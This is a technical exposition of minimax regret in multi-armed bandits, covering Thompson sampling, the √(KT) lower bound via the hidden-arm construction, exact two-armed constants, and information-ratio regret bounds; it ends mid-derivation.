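# Minimax regret in multi-armed bandits: deriving the √(KT) rate and testing Bayesian agents against it

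## The bandit problem and the ways of measuring regret

The multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice among options of unknown value. An agent has K actions, called arms, and T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round it picks one arm and receives a random reward from that arm, without seeing what rewards the other arms would have given. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. An arm with a short or unlucky record may be better than the arm with the best record so far, and the agent can only find out by pulling it more.

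Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, the field's main recent textbook, trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who was troubled by medical trials that keep assigning patients to a treatment after it has begun to look worse. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals and people learn, commissioned a slot machine with two levers. Ordinary slot machines were already called "one-armed bandits." Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements and page layouts. Most of the theory concerns how much reward an agent must give up because it starts without knowing the arms' reward distributions.

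### Instances, policies and regret

In the simplest version, each arm a is a Bernoulli arm with mean μ_a, which gives a reward of 1 with probability μ_a and 0 otherwise. An instance of the problem is a list of means (μ_1, …, μ_K) that stays fixed for all T rounds and is unknown to the agent. In the general version, each arm can have any reward distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. An instance ν is then a list of K distributions, and μ_a is the mean of the a-th.

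Write A_t for the arm that the agent plays in round t and X_t for the reward. The history before round t is the sequence A_1, X_1, …, A_{t−1}, X_{t−1}. A policy π is a rule that turns each possible history into a probability distribution over the K arms, and for mathematical purposes the agent simply is its policy. Let μ* be the largest of the means. The gap of arm a is Δ_a = μ* − μ_a, and the regret of π on ν is

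R_T(π, ν) = T μ* − E[X_1 + … + X_T].

Each pull of arm a adds Δ_a to the regret on average, so the expected regret equals the sum over arms of Δ_a × E[N_a], where N_a is the number of times arm a is pulled. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that this decomposition is the basis of almost every proof about stochastic bandits, in which each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution.

The two formulas give the same regret in a small example with two arms, whose means are 0.8 and 0.4, and a horizon of T = 3. The agent picks the first arm at random, stays with an arm after a 1 and switches after a 0, a rule that Robbins (1952) used as a first example in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. It plays the better arm in round 1 with probability 0.5. After playing the better arm, it plays it again with probability 0.8, and after playing the worse arm, it switches to the better one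 with probability 0.6. The probability of playing the better arm is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 in round 2 and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74 in round 3. The expected number of pulls of the worse arm is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.26 = 1.06, and with a gap of 0.4 the regret is 0.424. The first formula gives the same value, since the better arm alone would earn 2.4 and the rule earns 1.976 on average.

The same recursion converges to 0.75, so this agent spends a quarter of its rounds on the worse arm however long it plays. It loses an average of 0.1 per round, or about 1,000 over T = 10,000. Its regret grows in proportion to T, which shows that it never finishes learning.

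### From one instance to all of them

Regret depends on the instance, and nobody who designs an agent knows the instance in advance. An agent that always plays arm 1 has zero regret whenever arm 1 is best. There are two usual ways of boiling the many numbers R_T(π, ν) down to one. The worst-case regret of an agent is its largest regret over a stated class of instances, here all instances with rewards between 0 and 1:

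sup_ν R_T(π, ν).

The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any agent can achieve:

R*_T = inf_π sup_ν R_T(π, ν).

The other way is to average. A prior Q is a probability distribution over instances. If it gives probability q_i to instance ν_i, the Bayesian regret of π under Q is

BR_T(π, Q) = Σ_i q_i R_T(π, ν_i),

with an integral in place of the sum when Q is continuous. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so for every agent and every prior

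BR_T(π, Q) = Σ_i q_i R_T(π, ν_i) ≤ Σ_i q_i sup_ν R_T(π, ν)
= sup_ν R_T(π, ν).

This inequality implies that any upper bound on an agent's worst-case regret also bounds its Bayesian regret under every prior. It also implies that if there is a prior under which every agent has Bayesian regret of at least b, then every agent has worst-case regret of at least b. We can therefore prove that a problem is hard by finding such a prior.

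A single agent's worst-case regret can be much larger than its Bayesian regret. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.99 to an instance in which arm 1 is best and 0.01 to one in which arm 1 is worse than arm 2 by 0.5. An agent that always plays arm 1 has a Bayesian regret of 50 over 10,000 rounds and a worst-case regret of at least 5,000. However, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) proved in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* that the minimax regret equals the Bayesian regret of the best agent under the least favourable prior, which is the prior under which the lowest achievable Bayesian regret is highest.

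### Robbins's learner and the Bayesian planner

The two summaries reflect different ideas of what the problem is. Robbins assumed that the experimenter knows only that the two coins belong to some class, and wanted a rule that does well whichever coins in the class they are. The worst pair for the stay-or-switch rule has heads probabilities 0 and 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586. With these coins, the rule's long-run loss is about 0.172 heads per toss compared with always tossing the better coin. Robbins then defined the smallest worst-case loss per toss that any rule can reach, which is R*_T divided by T, and left its value as an open question.

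Some rules drive the loss per toss to zero for every pair of coins. One such rule reserves two sparse sets of rounds for forced tosses, one for each coin, and in all other rounds tosses the coin with the higher average so far. The forced tosses make both averages converge to the true means, and because they are a vanishing share of all tosses, their contribution to the loss per toss also goes to zero. This argument doesn't show how fast the loss per toss falls, which the √(KT) theory does.

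The Bayesian planner takes its prior as given, so minimising Bayesian regret is a well-defined optimisation. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, call it "merely a computational problem". Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, treat it as a planning problem whose state is the posterior, which is the prior updated by Bayes' rule on the rewards so far. Playing an arm moves the agent from one posterior to the next with probabilities it can calculate. An ideal planner would work backwards from the last round to find the best arm for every state.

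The optimal plan is hard to compute. With K = 10 independent Bernoulli arms, the state is a count of 1s and 0s for each arm, twenty numbers in all, and over T = 10,000 rounds there are about 4 × 10^61 possible states. John Gittins showed in 1979 that the computation splits into one manageable calculation per arm when the arms are independent under the prior and the planner discounts future rewards. But discounting changes the objective. Qu and colleagues point out that the optimal discounted policy eventually settles on a single arm, with positive probability the wrong one, and its undiscounted regret can then grow in proportion to T. When the arms are dependent, as when the agent knows the K reward distributions but not which arm has which, Bubeck and Liu think that finding the exact optimum is computationally hopeless in general. They instead keep the prior, replace the optimal plan with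 a simple rule, and measure how much Bayesian regret the rule incurs, a compromise that most later work shares.

### Beta priors and Thompson sampling

For Bernoulli arms the updating is easy arithmetic. The convenient prior for an unknown mean x is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(α−1) (1−x)^(β−1) and whose mean is α/(α+β). Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. By Bayes' rule a reward of 1 multiplies the density by x and a reward of 0 multiplies it by 1−x, so the posterior is again a Beta distribution:

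Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α+1, β) after a 1, and Beta(α, β+1) after a 0.

An arm with a Beta(1,1) prior that gives a reward of 1 in two of five pulls has a Beta(3,4) posterior, with mean 3/7. The two parameters are the counts of successes and failures, each plus one.

Thompson sampling, the rule from the 1933 article, plays each arm with its current posterior probability of being the best. Nobody has to calculate those probabilities. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give the Bernoulli version, which repeats three steps in every round:

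1. For each arm a, draw a number θ_a at random from that arm's current Beta(α_a, β_a).
2. Play the arm whose draw is largest.
3. Observe the reward X. For the played arm only, add X to α and 1 − X to β.

The agent draws a plausible value for the arm's success probability. Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading in which the agent instead draws a plausible outcome, a 0 or a 1, which would be a different and worse algorithm.

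Here is one possible run on two arms, both starting from the uniform prior. The draws are invented, but the probabilities are exact.

| Round | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Chance of playing arm 1 | Draws | Arm played | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,1) | 1/2 | 0.35 and 0.62 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,2) | 2/3 | 0.58 and 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Beta(2,1) | Beta(1,2) | 5/6 | 0.49 and 0.55 | 2 | 1 |

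In round 3 the posterior means are 2/3 for arm 1 and 1/3 for arm 2, so an agent that always played the arm with the higher mean would have played arm 1. Thompson sampling had a one in six chance of playing arm 2, and it played arm 2 and won. The posteriors are now Beta(2,1) and Beta(2,2), and the chance of playing arm 1 falls from 5/6 to 7/10 in round 4.

Exploration of this kind increases regret early on. If the true means are 0.8 and 0.4, Thompson sampling with uniform priors has a regret of 0.525 over three rounds, compared with 0.424 for the stay-or-switch rule. Thompson sampling does better later, as its probabilities concentrate on the better arm. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with means 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in 10,000 runs of 1,000 rounds. The agent that always played the arm with the highest posterior mean sometimes stuck to a poor arm permanently. Two early successes on the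 0.7 arm were enough, since the untried arms still had an estimated mean of 0.5. By the end, Thompson sampling was playing the best arm in the vast majority of runs.

The update works only for rewards of 0 or 1. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, extended the algorithm to any rewards between 0 and 1. If the reward is 0.7, the agent draws a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise, then updates on the draw. The drawn reward has the same mean as the real one, so the gaps do not change. The agent loses some information, but the arithmetic stays simple.

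### Entropy, divergence and information

Thompson sampling explores less as the posterior settles on one arm, and the proofs about it need a way to measure how unsettled the posterior is. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, take three standard quantities from information theory. Let A* be the best arm, which is random from the agent's point of view, and let p_a be the posterior probability that it is arm a. The entropy of A* is

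H(A*) = −Σ_a p_a ln p_a.

The entropy of the agent's posterior over which arm is best is 0 when the agent is certain and at most ln K, which is about 2.30 for K = 10. The tutorial gives an example with three arms. The first has 600 successes in 1,000 pulls, the second 400 in 1,000 and the third 2 in 5, and their posterior probabilities of being best are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The entropy is 0.47, against a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the arm with five pulls.

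The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different two distributions P and Q are:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence of a coin with heads probability 0.6 relative to a fair coin is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020. For a coin with heads probability 0.7 it is 0.082, about four times as large, though the difference in means has only doubled. Between nearby distributions the divergence grows roughly as the square of the difference in means, which is why detecting small gaps takes so many samples.

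Mutual information is the expected drop in entropy from seeing an observation X:

I(A*; X) = H(A*) − E[H(A* | X)].

Suppose the agent knows that one of two arms has mean 0.6 and the other 0.4, and thinks each assignment equally likely. Its entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. After one pull of arm 1, whatever the result, the posterior gives one assignment probability 0.6 and the other 0.4, with entropy 0.673. The pull therefore reduces the entropy by 0.020, about 3 per cent. The divergence was also 0.020 because mutual information equals the average divergence between the distribution of X when the best arm is known and its distribution when it is not.

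### Two meanings of "prior-free"

Papers in this field attach the label "prior-free" to two different kinds of guarantee. Bubeck and Liu use it for a bound on Bayesian regret that names no particular prior. Writing TS_Q for Thompson sampling run with prior Q, and B for the bound, their kind of statement is

for every prior Q, BR_T(TS_Q, Q) ≤ B,

and they prove it with B = 14√(KT). The agent knows Q, and nature draws the instance from that same Q. In the other sense the agent has no prior at all, or has one only as a piece of machinery, and must do well on every instance:

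for every instance ν, R_T(π, ν) ≤ B.

In the first statement the agent changes with the prior, while in the second a single agent π faces every bandit. Applying the first statement to a prior Q that puts all its mass on ν does not prove the second. TS_Q then always plays the best arm and has zero regret, which implies nothing about an agent with any other prior.

A two-armed example shows how much this matters. Arm 1 is known to have mean 0.5. The prior gives arm 2 a mean of 0.4, except for a one-in-a-million chance that its mean is 0.6. Thompson sampling with this prior has a Bayesian regret below 0.002 over 10,000 rounds. Now suppose that arm 2 really has mean 0.6. Pulls of arm 1 carry no information about arm 2, so the agent's chance of trying arm 2 stays at one in a million per round until it does so, and with probability 0.99 it never does. Its regret on this instance is at least 990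 out of a possible 1,000, while √(KT) is about 141. The Bayesian regret bound still holds easily, but it covers only the average over instances drawn from the agent's own prior. An evaluator who doubts the prior cannot use it to bound the regret on a particular instance.

A regret bound for Thompson sampling can either average over a prior on instances or hold on each instance, and *Bandit Algorithms* treats the two analyses separately. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states a bound of order √(KT ln T) for Thompson sampling with Beta priors. The Beta prior is part of the agent's design, and the bound holds on each instance without averaging over that prior. Russo and Van Roy's bounds average over the prior, but they allow any prior, including ones under which the arms are dependent.

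### The √(KT) rate

For rewards between 0 and 1, and a horizon at least as long as the number of arms, the minimax regret is of order √(KT). There are constants c and C that depend on neither K nor T such that

c√(KT) ≤ R*_T ≤ C√(KT).

With K = 10 and T = 10,000, √(KT) is about 316, or 0.03 per round. Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2019 paper gives an upper bound with C = √2, so the regret is at most 447. The bound holds even for adversarial bandits, where an opponent may fix any sequence of rewards in advance and the agent competes with the single best arm in hindsight. For the lower bound, Bubeck and Liu cite a prior under which every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20. By the two-line inequality, every agent then has a worst-case regret of at least 16 in this example. The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of 28, which is a large gap for predicting an actual loss,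 but both bounds scale as √(KT). Four times as many rounds doubles the regret and halves the loss per round, and four times as many arms also doubles the regret.

The √(KT) rate describes the hardest instance for each horizon, and many instances are much easier. When the gaps are wide, good algorithms have regret that grows only logarithmically in T. Lattimore and Szepesvári explain in their book that the two results are consistent because the logarithmic bounds include a factor of one over the gap, which can be very large when the gaps are small.

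## The lower bound: why no agent can do better than order √(KT)

Proving an upper bound on the minimax regret takes only one good agent, but a lower bound must hold for every possible agent, including those that know T, randomise their choices or have unlimited computing power. The standard proof, which goes back to Auer et al. (2002), uses bandits in which one arm is slightly better than the other K − 1, which are all equal. A competent agent finds the better arm quickly if its advantage is large, and loses little by missing it if the advantage is tiny. The proof therefore uses an advantage in between, small enough that the agent needs most of its T rounds to find the better arm, but large enough that playing the other arms until then adds up to substantial regret.

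### The hidden arm

The proof uses a fixed gap Δ of at most 1/4. In the instance ν_i, all arms are Bernoulli, arm i has mean 1/2 + Δ, and the others have mean 1/2. The index i is chosen uniformly at random from the K arms. The agent may know all of this, including Δ, but not i. The proof also uses a reference instance ν_0, in which every arm has mean 1/2. This instance is never drawn and is used only for comparison. E_0 and E_i denote expectations when the agent plays ν_0 and ν_i.

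On ν_i each pull of a wrong arm adds Δ to the regret, so the regret is Δ(T − E_i[N_i]), where E_i[N_i] is the expected number of pulls of the good arm. We must show that E_i[N_i] is well below T for a typical i.

On ν_0 the pulls of the K arms add up to T, so E_0[N_i] averages T/K over the arms. At least one arm therefore gets T/K pulls or fewer in expectation, which is 1,000 pulls when K = 10 and T = 10,000.

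**Comparing histories.** Let P_0 and P_i be the probability distributions of the whole T-round history on ν_0 and ν_i. The Kullback–Leibler divergence obeys a chain rule: the divergence between two histories is the sum of the expected divergences of the individual rounds, given what came before. The agent follows the same policy on both instances, so its choices contribute nothing. A pull of any arm other than i contributes nothing either, because that arm has the same reward distribution on both. Each pull of arm i contributes the divergence between a coin with heads probability 1/2 and one with 1/2 + Δ, which is

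d(Δ) = −½ ln(1 − 4Δ²).

This is about 2Δ² for small gaps and at most 2.31Δ² for gaps up to 1/4. The total is therefore

D(P_0‖P_i) = E_0[N_i] × d(Δ),

which averages to about 2TΔ²/K. The expectation on the right belongs to the reference instance, where the pulls average T/K whatever the agent does. That is the reason for measuring the divergence from P_0 to P_i and not the other way round.

**Limiting detection.** Pinsker's inequality turns a small divergence into a limit on how differently the agent can behave. Take any quantity between 0 and 1 that can be computed from the history. Its expected values under P_0 and P_i differ by at most √(D(P_0‖P_i)/2). The share of rounds spent on arm i is such a quantity, so

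E_i[N_i]/T ≤ E_0[N_i]/T + √(E_0[N_i] d(Δ)/2).

Now average over i. The first term on the right becomes 1/K. The average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the second term becomes at most √(T d(Δ)/(2K)). Substituting into the regret gives

average regret over i ≥ TΔ × (1 − 1/K − √(T d(Δ)/(2K))).

We choose the gap Δ = ¼√(K/T), which is at most 1/4 whenever T ≥ K. The square root is then at most 0.27 and 1/K is at most 1/2, so the bracket is at least 0.23. The regret is therefore at least 0.057√(KT), which is more than √(KT)/20.

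Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove the same inequality with arm means of (1 − Δ)/2 and (1 + Δ)/2. They first prove it for deterministic agents, whose choices are a fixed function of the history. A randomising agent is equivalent to choosing a deterministic agent at random, so the bound holds for it too.

The constant 1/20 has to work for K = 2, where an agent that guesses is right half the time, but the same inequality gives a larger bound for ten arms. Let Δ = 0.45√(K/T) ≈ 0.0142. On the reference instance a typical arm gets 1,000 pulls, which produce a divergence of 0.405, so Pinsker's inequality limits the agent's shift toward the good arm to 45 per cent of its rounds. Adding the 10 per cent it would have spent there anyway, the agent plays the good arm in at most 55 per cent of the rounds on average.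 It therefore plays other arms in at least 4,500 rounds and loses 0.0142 in each, for a regret of at least 64. This is about four times the bound from the published constant and within a factor of 7 of the upper bound of 447.

The result is plausible because the average of 1,000 coin tosses has a standard error of 0.016, which is larger than the gap the agent is trying to detect.

### The prior inside the proof

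A worst-case bound does not require averaging over i. For any given agent, we can make the arm it plays least on ν_0 the good one. The same calculation shows that the agent has large regret on this instance, though the choice of instance depends on the agent.

Averaging proves the stronger result that under a single prior, the uniform distribution over ν_1, …, ν_K, every agent has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20. The lower bound for agents without priors follows from this Bayesian bound, which holds even for a planner that knows the prior, Δ and T and computes the optimal plan exactly. Any bound on Bayesian regret that holds for every prior must therefore grow at least as fast as √(KT). The prior changes with the horizon, since its gap shrinks like 1/√T.

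The choice of Δ above needed T ≥ K. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, state the bound for every horizon and every K ≥ 2 as

(1/20) × min{√(KT), T}.

When T < K, setting Δ = 1/4 in the averaged inequality gives a regret of at least 0.057T, so regret is proportional to the number of rounds. An agent with 1,000 arms and 100 rounds can try at most a tenth of the arms, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of never trying the good one. With a gap of 1/4, its regret is at least 22.5.

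### Exact constants for two arms

Pinsker's inequality is crude, and the two-armed case shows how crude. For K = 2, the 1/20 bound gives 0.07√T, or about 7 over 10,000 rounds. *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit* (Kobzar and Kohn, 2022) finds the exact leading term for the special case where the two means add up to 1, at 1/2 + Δ/2 and 1/2 − Δ/2.

In this symmetric problem, a 0 from one arm is exactly as informative as a 1 from the other, so the agent learns the same amount whichever arm it plays and has no reason to explore. Each 1 from arm 1 and each 0 from arm 2 counts as a vote for arm 1, and the opposite results count as votes for arm 2. J. A. Bather showed in 1983 that playing the arm with more votes, and tossing a coin when they tie, is optimal for an agent that thinks the two assignments equally likely. He also showed that this policy's Bayesian regret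 in the worst case over Δ is about 0.265√T. Kobzar and Kohn proved that the policy is also minimax optimal, so 0.265√T is the minimax regret of the symmetric problem to leading order.

Their proof treats the vote margin as a random walk and approximates the regret by the solution of a heat equation, with an error that stays bounded as T grows. A normal approximation is enough to recover the constant. After t rounds the margin in favour of the better arm has mean Δt and variance close to t. The agent is therefore wrong with probability Φ(−Δ√t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Each wrong round costs Δ. Writing Δ = γ/√T and summing over rounds gives

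regret ≈ √T × γ ∫₀¹ Φ(−γ√s) ds.

The largest value is 0.265√T, at γ ≈ 1.27. The formula gives these regrets for T = 10,000:

| Gap | Share of rounds on the worse arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47% | 4.7 |
| 0.005 | 37% | 18.5 |
| 0.0127 | 21% | 26.5 |
| 0.03 | 5.5% | 16.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5.0 |

When the gap Δ is much smaller than 1/√T, the agent cannot tell the arms apart within the horizon, and its regret is close to ΔT/2, the same as choosing arms uniformly at random. When Δ is much larger than 1/√T, the regret is close to 1/(2Δ) and does not depend on T. The agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² rounds to tell the arms apart, and it loses at most Δ in each of them. Only gaps of order 1/√T produce regret of order √T.

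Kobzar and Kohn use "pseudoregret" for what this report calls regret, and reserve "regret" for a comparison with whichever arm earns more in that run. Under that stricter comparison, the minimax value is 0.286√T and the worst gap is smaller, about 0.71/√T. Most of this regret comes from luck. If both arms are fair coins, the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward, but the luckier arm still beats the agent by 0.282√T on average, or 28 rewards over 10,000 rounds.

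### Two arms in general

If the means don't have to add up to 1, pulling one arm gives no information about the other, so the agent has to explore and the problem is harder. Walter Vogel proved an asymptotic theorem for two Bernoulli arms in 1960, and *Two-Armed Bandit Problem, Data Processing, and Parallel Version of the Mirror Descent Algorithm* (Kolnogorov, Nazin and Shiyan, 2017) restates it with Bather's improved lower constant. For large T, the minimax regret lies between 0.612√(DT) and 0.752√(DT), where D = 1/4 is the largest variance a Bernoulli reward can have. This puts it between 0.306√T and 0.376√T.

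Vogel's upper constant comes from a simple agent. It alternates between the arms until their total rewards differ by 0.584√(DT), then plays the arm that is ahead for all remaining rounds. For T = 10,000, this threshold is about 29, and the agent does worst when both means are close to 1/2 and differ by about 0.019. Even there, its regret is only 23 per cent above the lower constant.

Computing the minimax agent exactly is much harder, and virtually impossible from five rounds onward according to Kolnogorov (2017, *Batch Data Processing and Gaussian Two-Armed Bandit*). Kolnogorov instead uses the equality between the minimax regret and the Bayesian regret under the worst prior, and narrows down the form of that prior. When rewards are normally distributed, swapping the arms or shifting both means by the same amount does not change the best agent's regret. The best agent's Bayesian regret is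 also a concave function of the prior, so mixing a prior with its swapped and shifted copies never lowers that regret. We can therefore assume that the worst prior treats the arms symmetrically and spreads their overall level evenly over a very wide range. Only the distribution of the gap between the means remains to be found, which makes it feasible to work backwards from the last round.

For normal rewards, the resulting minimax regret is 0.637√(DT), or 0.32√T when the variance D is that of a fair coin. Kolnogorov extends this result to Bernoulli arms by grouping the rewards into batches, since the sum of many Bernoulli rewards is nearly normal. Using fifty batches raises the maximum loss by only about 2 per cent, provided the two means are close. If they are far apart, the agent needs smaller batches at the start to avoid wasting whole batches on an obviously bad arm. The extension relies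 on numerical work and a central-limit argument, but its result is consistent with the Vogel–Bather range, near the lower end. For T = 10,000, the minimax regret with two arms is about 32, compared with 26.5 in the symmetric problem, so having to explore adds about a fifth.

The information-theoretic bound of 7 was too low by a factor of more than four. There is no comparably exact result for more than two arms, and Kobzar and Kohn describe the hidden-arm construction as essentially the only known source of lower bounds in that case.

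All these figures are expectations, and a single run can go much worse. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) has a bound for two arms with Gaussian rewards on the loss that an agent cannot rule out with probability better than 1 − δ on its worst instance. That loss is at least

√(T ln(1/(4δ(1 − δ)))/2).

The bound also grows as √T, and lowering the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises it by about 40 per cent.

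### Logarithmic regret on a fixed instance

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret on a fixed instance grows at least logarithmically in T, and that some agents achieve this. For Bernoulli arms their lower bound is

R_T / ln T ≥ Σ_a Δ_a / D(μ_a‖μ*) in the limit of large T,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and D(μ_a‖μ*) is the divergence between coins with those two means. The bound applies to agents whose regret on every instance eventually grows more slowly than any power of T. Without such a condition, the agent that always plays arm 1 would be a counterexample.

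This result and the √(KT) bound come from the same inequality. Garivier and colleagues prove that for any two instances ν and ν′, and any quantity Z between 0 and 1 computed from the history,

Σ_a E_ν[N_a] D(ν_a‖ν′_a) ≥ D(E_ν[Z]‖E_ν′[Z]),

where the right-hand side is again a divergence between two coins. Take an instance ν and an inferior arm a. Build ν′ by raising the mean of arm a until it is just above μ*, and let Z be the share of rounds spent on arm a. A good agent spends almost no rounds on arm a under ν and almost all of them under ν′. Under ν′ the share it spends elsewhere must shrink nearly as fast as 1/T, which makes the right-hand side approximately ln T. Only arm a differs between the instances, so the left-hand side is close to E_ν[N_a] × D(μ_a‖μ*). The agent must therefore pull arm a at least about ln T / D(μ_a‖μ*) times.

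In the hidden-arm proof, the divergence between histories stays below a constant, so the agent makes mistakes in a constant share of rounds. An agent with logarithmic regret must get its error rate down to order 1/T, which requires a divergence of ln T.

Lai and Robbins fix the instance and let T grow, whereas in the minimax bound T is fixed first and the instance is chosen for that T. Suppose that one arm has mean 0.6 and nine have mean 0.5. As T increases from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the Lai–Robbins expression rises by half, from 406 to 609, while √(KT) rises tenfold, from 316 to 3,162. The gap in the hidden-arm proof shrinks from 0.0142 to 0.00142, and the instance that was hardest at the shorter horizon is no longer the hardest at the longer one. The agent's regret on that instance can slow to logarithmic growth while its worst-case regret keeps growing like √T.

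The logarithmic expression is also a poor estimate of the regret when T is too small for the gap. With a hidden arm of gap 0.0142 and T = 10,000, the formula gives about 2,900, but an agent that played a wrong arm in every round would lose only 142. Garivier and colleagues found the same mismatch when they simulated Thompson sampling on six Bernoulli arms with means between 0.005 and 0.05. Averaged over 500 runs, its regret stayed below the asymptotic "lower bound" unless T was extremely large. They describe three phases of regret on any fixed instance. Regret grows almost linearly while the agent plays the arms about equally, then more slowly as the differences between arms become detectable, and logarithmically only at the end. With many arms, they note, the last phase may never arrive in practice.

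### How the class of instances fixes the rate

The √(KT) rate is for the class of all instances with rewards between 0 and 1. Enlarging or restricting the class can change the rate, because the proof needs the class to contain instances that are hard to tell apart and have different best arms.

Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for the Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, show that random guessing is minimax under mild conditions on the allowed pairs of arms. Unbounded rewards can make the problem this hard. Suppose an arm may pay 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, but if p is far below 1/T, the agent will almost certainly never see a payment, so it cannot distinguish this arm from one that always pays 0. The gap stays at 1 however long the horizon, so the regret is proportional to T.

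Extra knowledge can lower regret. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) gives a policy whose regret stays below a fixed number for all T when the agent knows the mean of the best arm and a positive lower bound on the gap. The agent can compare each arm with the known best mean, so pulls of the best arm confirm that it is best, and the agent need not keep returning to the others. Knowing the gap alone does not make bounded regret possible.

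A restriction on the number of good arms has a more gradual effect. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, study the class of instances in which exactly A of the K arms share the highest mean. The agent knows the number A but not which arms they are. For T ≥ K, the minimax regret is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

(K − A)√T / √(KA).

With K = 10 and T = 10,000, this expression is 285 when one arm is optimal, close to √(KT) = 316. It falls to 71 when five arms are optimal and to 10.5 when nine are.

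When A = 9, the agent can pick two arms at random and ignore the other eight for the whole run. Since only one arm is bad, at least one of the two is optimal. With probability 0.8 both are optimal and the regret is zero. With probability 0.2 one is bad and the agent faces a two-armed problem, in which Vogel's rule loses at most about 0.376√T ≈ 38 on Bernoulli arms. The expected regret is therefore at most about 7.5. The agent should draw two arms rather than one, because with a single random arm it would be stuck with the bad one a tenth of the time and could lose an amount proportional to T.

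The general algorithm of Ji and colleagues also draws a random subset of arms and runs a minimax-optimal bandit algorithm on it. When A is at most K/2, the subset has about K/A arms times a logarithmic factor, so it almost certainly contains an optimal arm. Earlier analyses of this method gave order √(KT/A), which is 105 for nine optimal arms. Those analyses left out the runs in which the subset contains only optimal arms and the regret is zero.

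The hidden-arm argument still gives the matching lower bound when A is small compared with K. Starting from an instance with A good arms, we raise the means of another A arms that the agent rarely plays above the rest. The agent has to search about K/A groups instead of K arms, so the regret is of order √(KT/A). The argument has to change when A is more than half of K, because any two instances then share an optimal arm, and an agent that always played it would have no regret on either. Ji and colleagues therefore compare a large collection of instances with a reference in which all arms are equal. On the reference, some set of K − A arms must receive at least a fraction (K − A)/K of the pulls. If the means of those arms are lowered by about 1/√T, the agent cannot detect the change, so it keeps pulling them at nearly the same rate and its regret is about (K − A)√T/K. With one bad arm in ten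 and T = 10,000, the agent pulls bad arms roughly 1,000 times and loses 0.01 each time, for a total regret of about 10.

An agent can reach the low rate only if it knows A at least roughly, or if A is a sizeable share of K. Ji and colleagues prove that if an agent is near-optimal for A optimal arms, then on some instance with a much smaller number B of optimal arms, its regret exceeds the best achievable rate by a factor of about √(A/B). With 1,000 arms, an agent tuned for 100 optimal ones draws a subset of perhaps ten arms, multiplied by the logarithmic factor. If only one arm is optimal, the subset will usually miss it, and the agent's regret can be about ten times that of an agent designed for that case.

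## Bounding Thompson sampling's regret by the information it gains

The lower bound holds because an agent can learn only a limited amount in T rounds. Russo and Van Roy used the same link between regret and information to prove an upper bound for Thompson sampling. They showed that its expected regret in a round can be large only if the round is also expected to reveal a lot about which arm is best. The agent's initial uncertainty about the best arm limits how much it can learn, and therefore its total regret. The result holds for every prior, as long as the instance is drawn from the prior the agent uses.

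### The information ratio

Consider an agent at the start of round t, with a posterior based on the rewards so far. Let r_t be the regret it expects in this round, averaged over the posterior and over its own random choice of arm. Let I_t be the mutual information between the best arm A* and the pair (A_t, X_t), the arm it plays and the reward it receives. The information ratio is

Γ_t = r_t² / I_t.

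In the earlier example, the two arms have means 0.6 and 0.4, and both assignments are equally likely. Thompson sampling plays the worse arm half the time and then loses 0.2, so its expected regret r is 0.1. One pull gives 0.020 nats of information (a nat is the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm), so the ratio of squared regret to information is about 0.5. The regret is squared so that this ratio stays almost the same when the arms are closer together. With means of 0.55 and 0.45, the expected regret halves and the information falls to about a quarter.

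An agent incurs more regret to learn the same amount when there are many unrelated arms. With ten Bernoulli arms and independent uniform priors, the best arm has an expected mean of 10/11 and a randomly chosen arm has an expected mean of 1/2, so the expected regret in the first round is r = 0.41. The first pull gives only 0.043 of the ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats needed to identify the best arm, because it reveals a good deal about one arm and very little about the other nine. The information ratio is therefore 0.41²/0.043 ≈ 3.9.

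### From the ratio to a regret bound

Suppose that Γ_t ≤ Γ in every round, whatever the history. Since r_t = √(Γ_t I_t), the Bayesian regret satisfies

BR_T = E[Σ_t r_t] = E[Σ_t √(Γ_t I_t)] ≤ √Γ × E[Σ_t √I_t].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of T square roots is at most the square root of T times the sum of the terms inside them. Applied to the sum and the expectation together, it gives

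BR_T ≤ √(Γ T × E[Σ_t I_t]).

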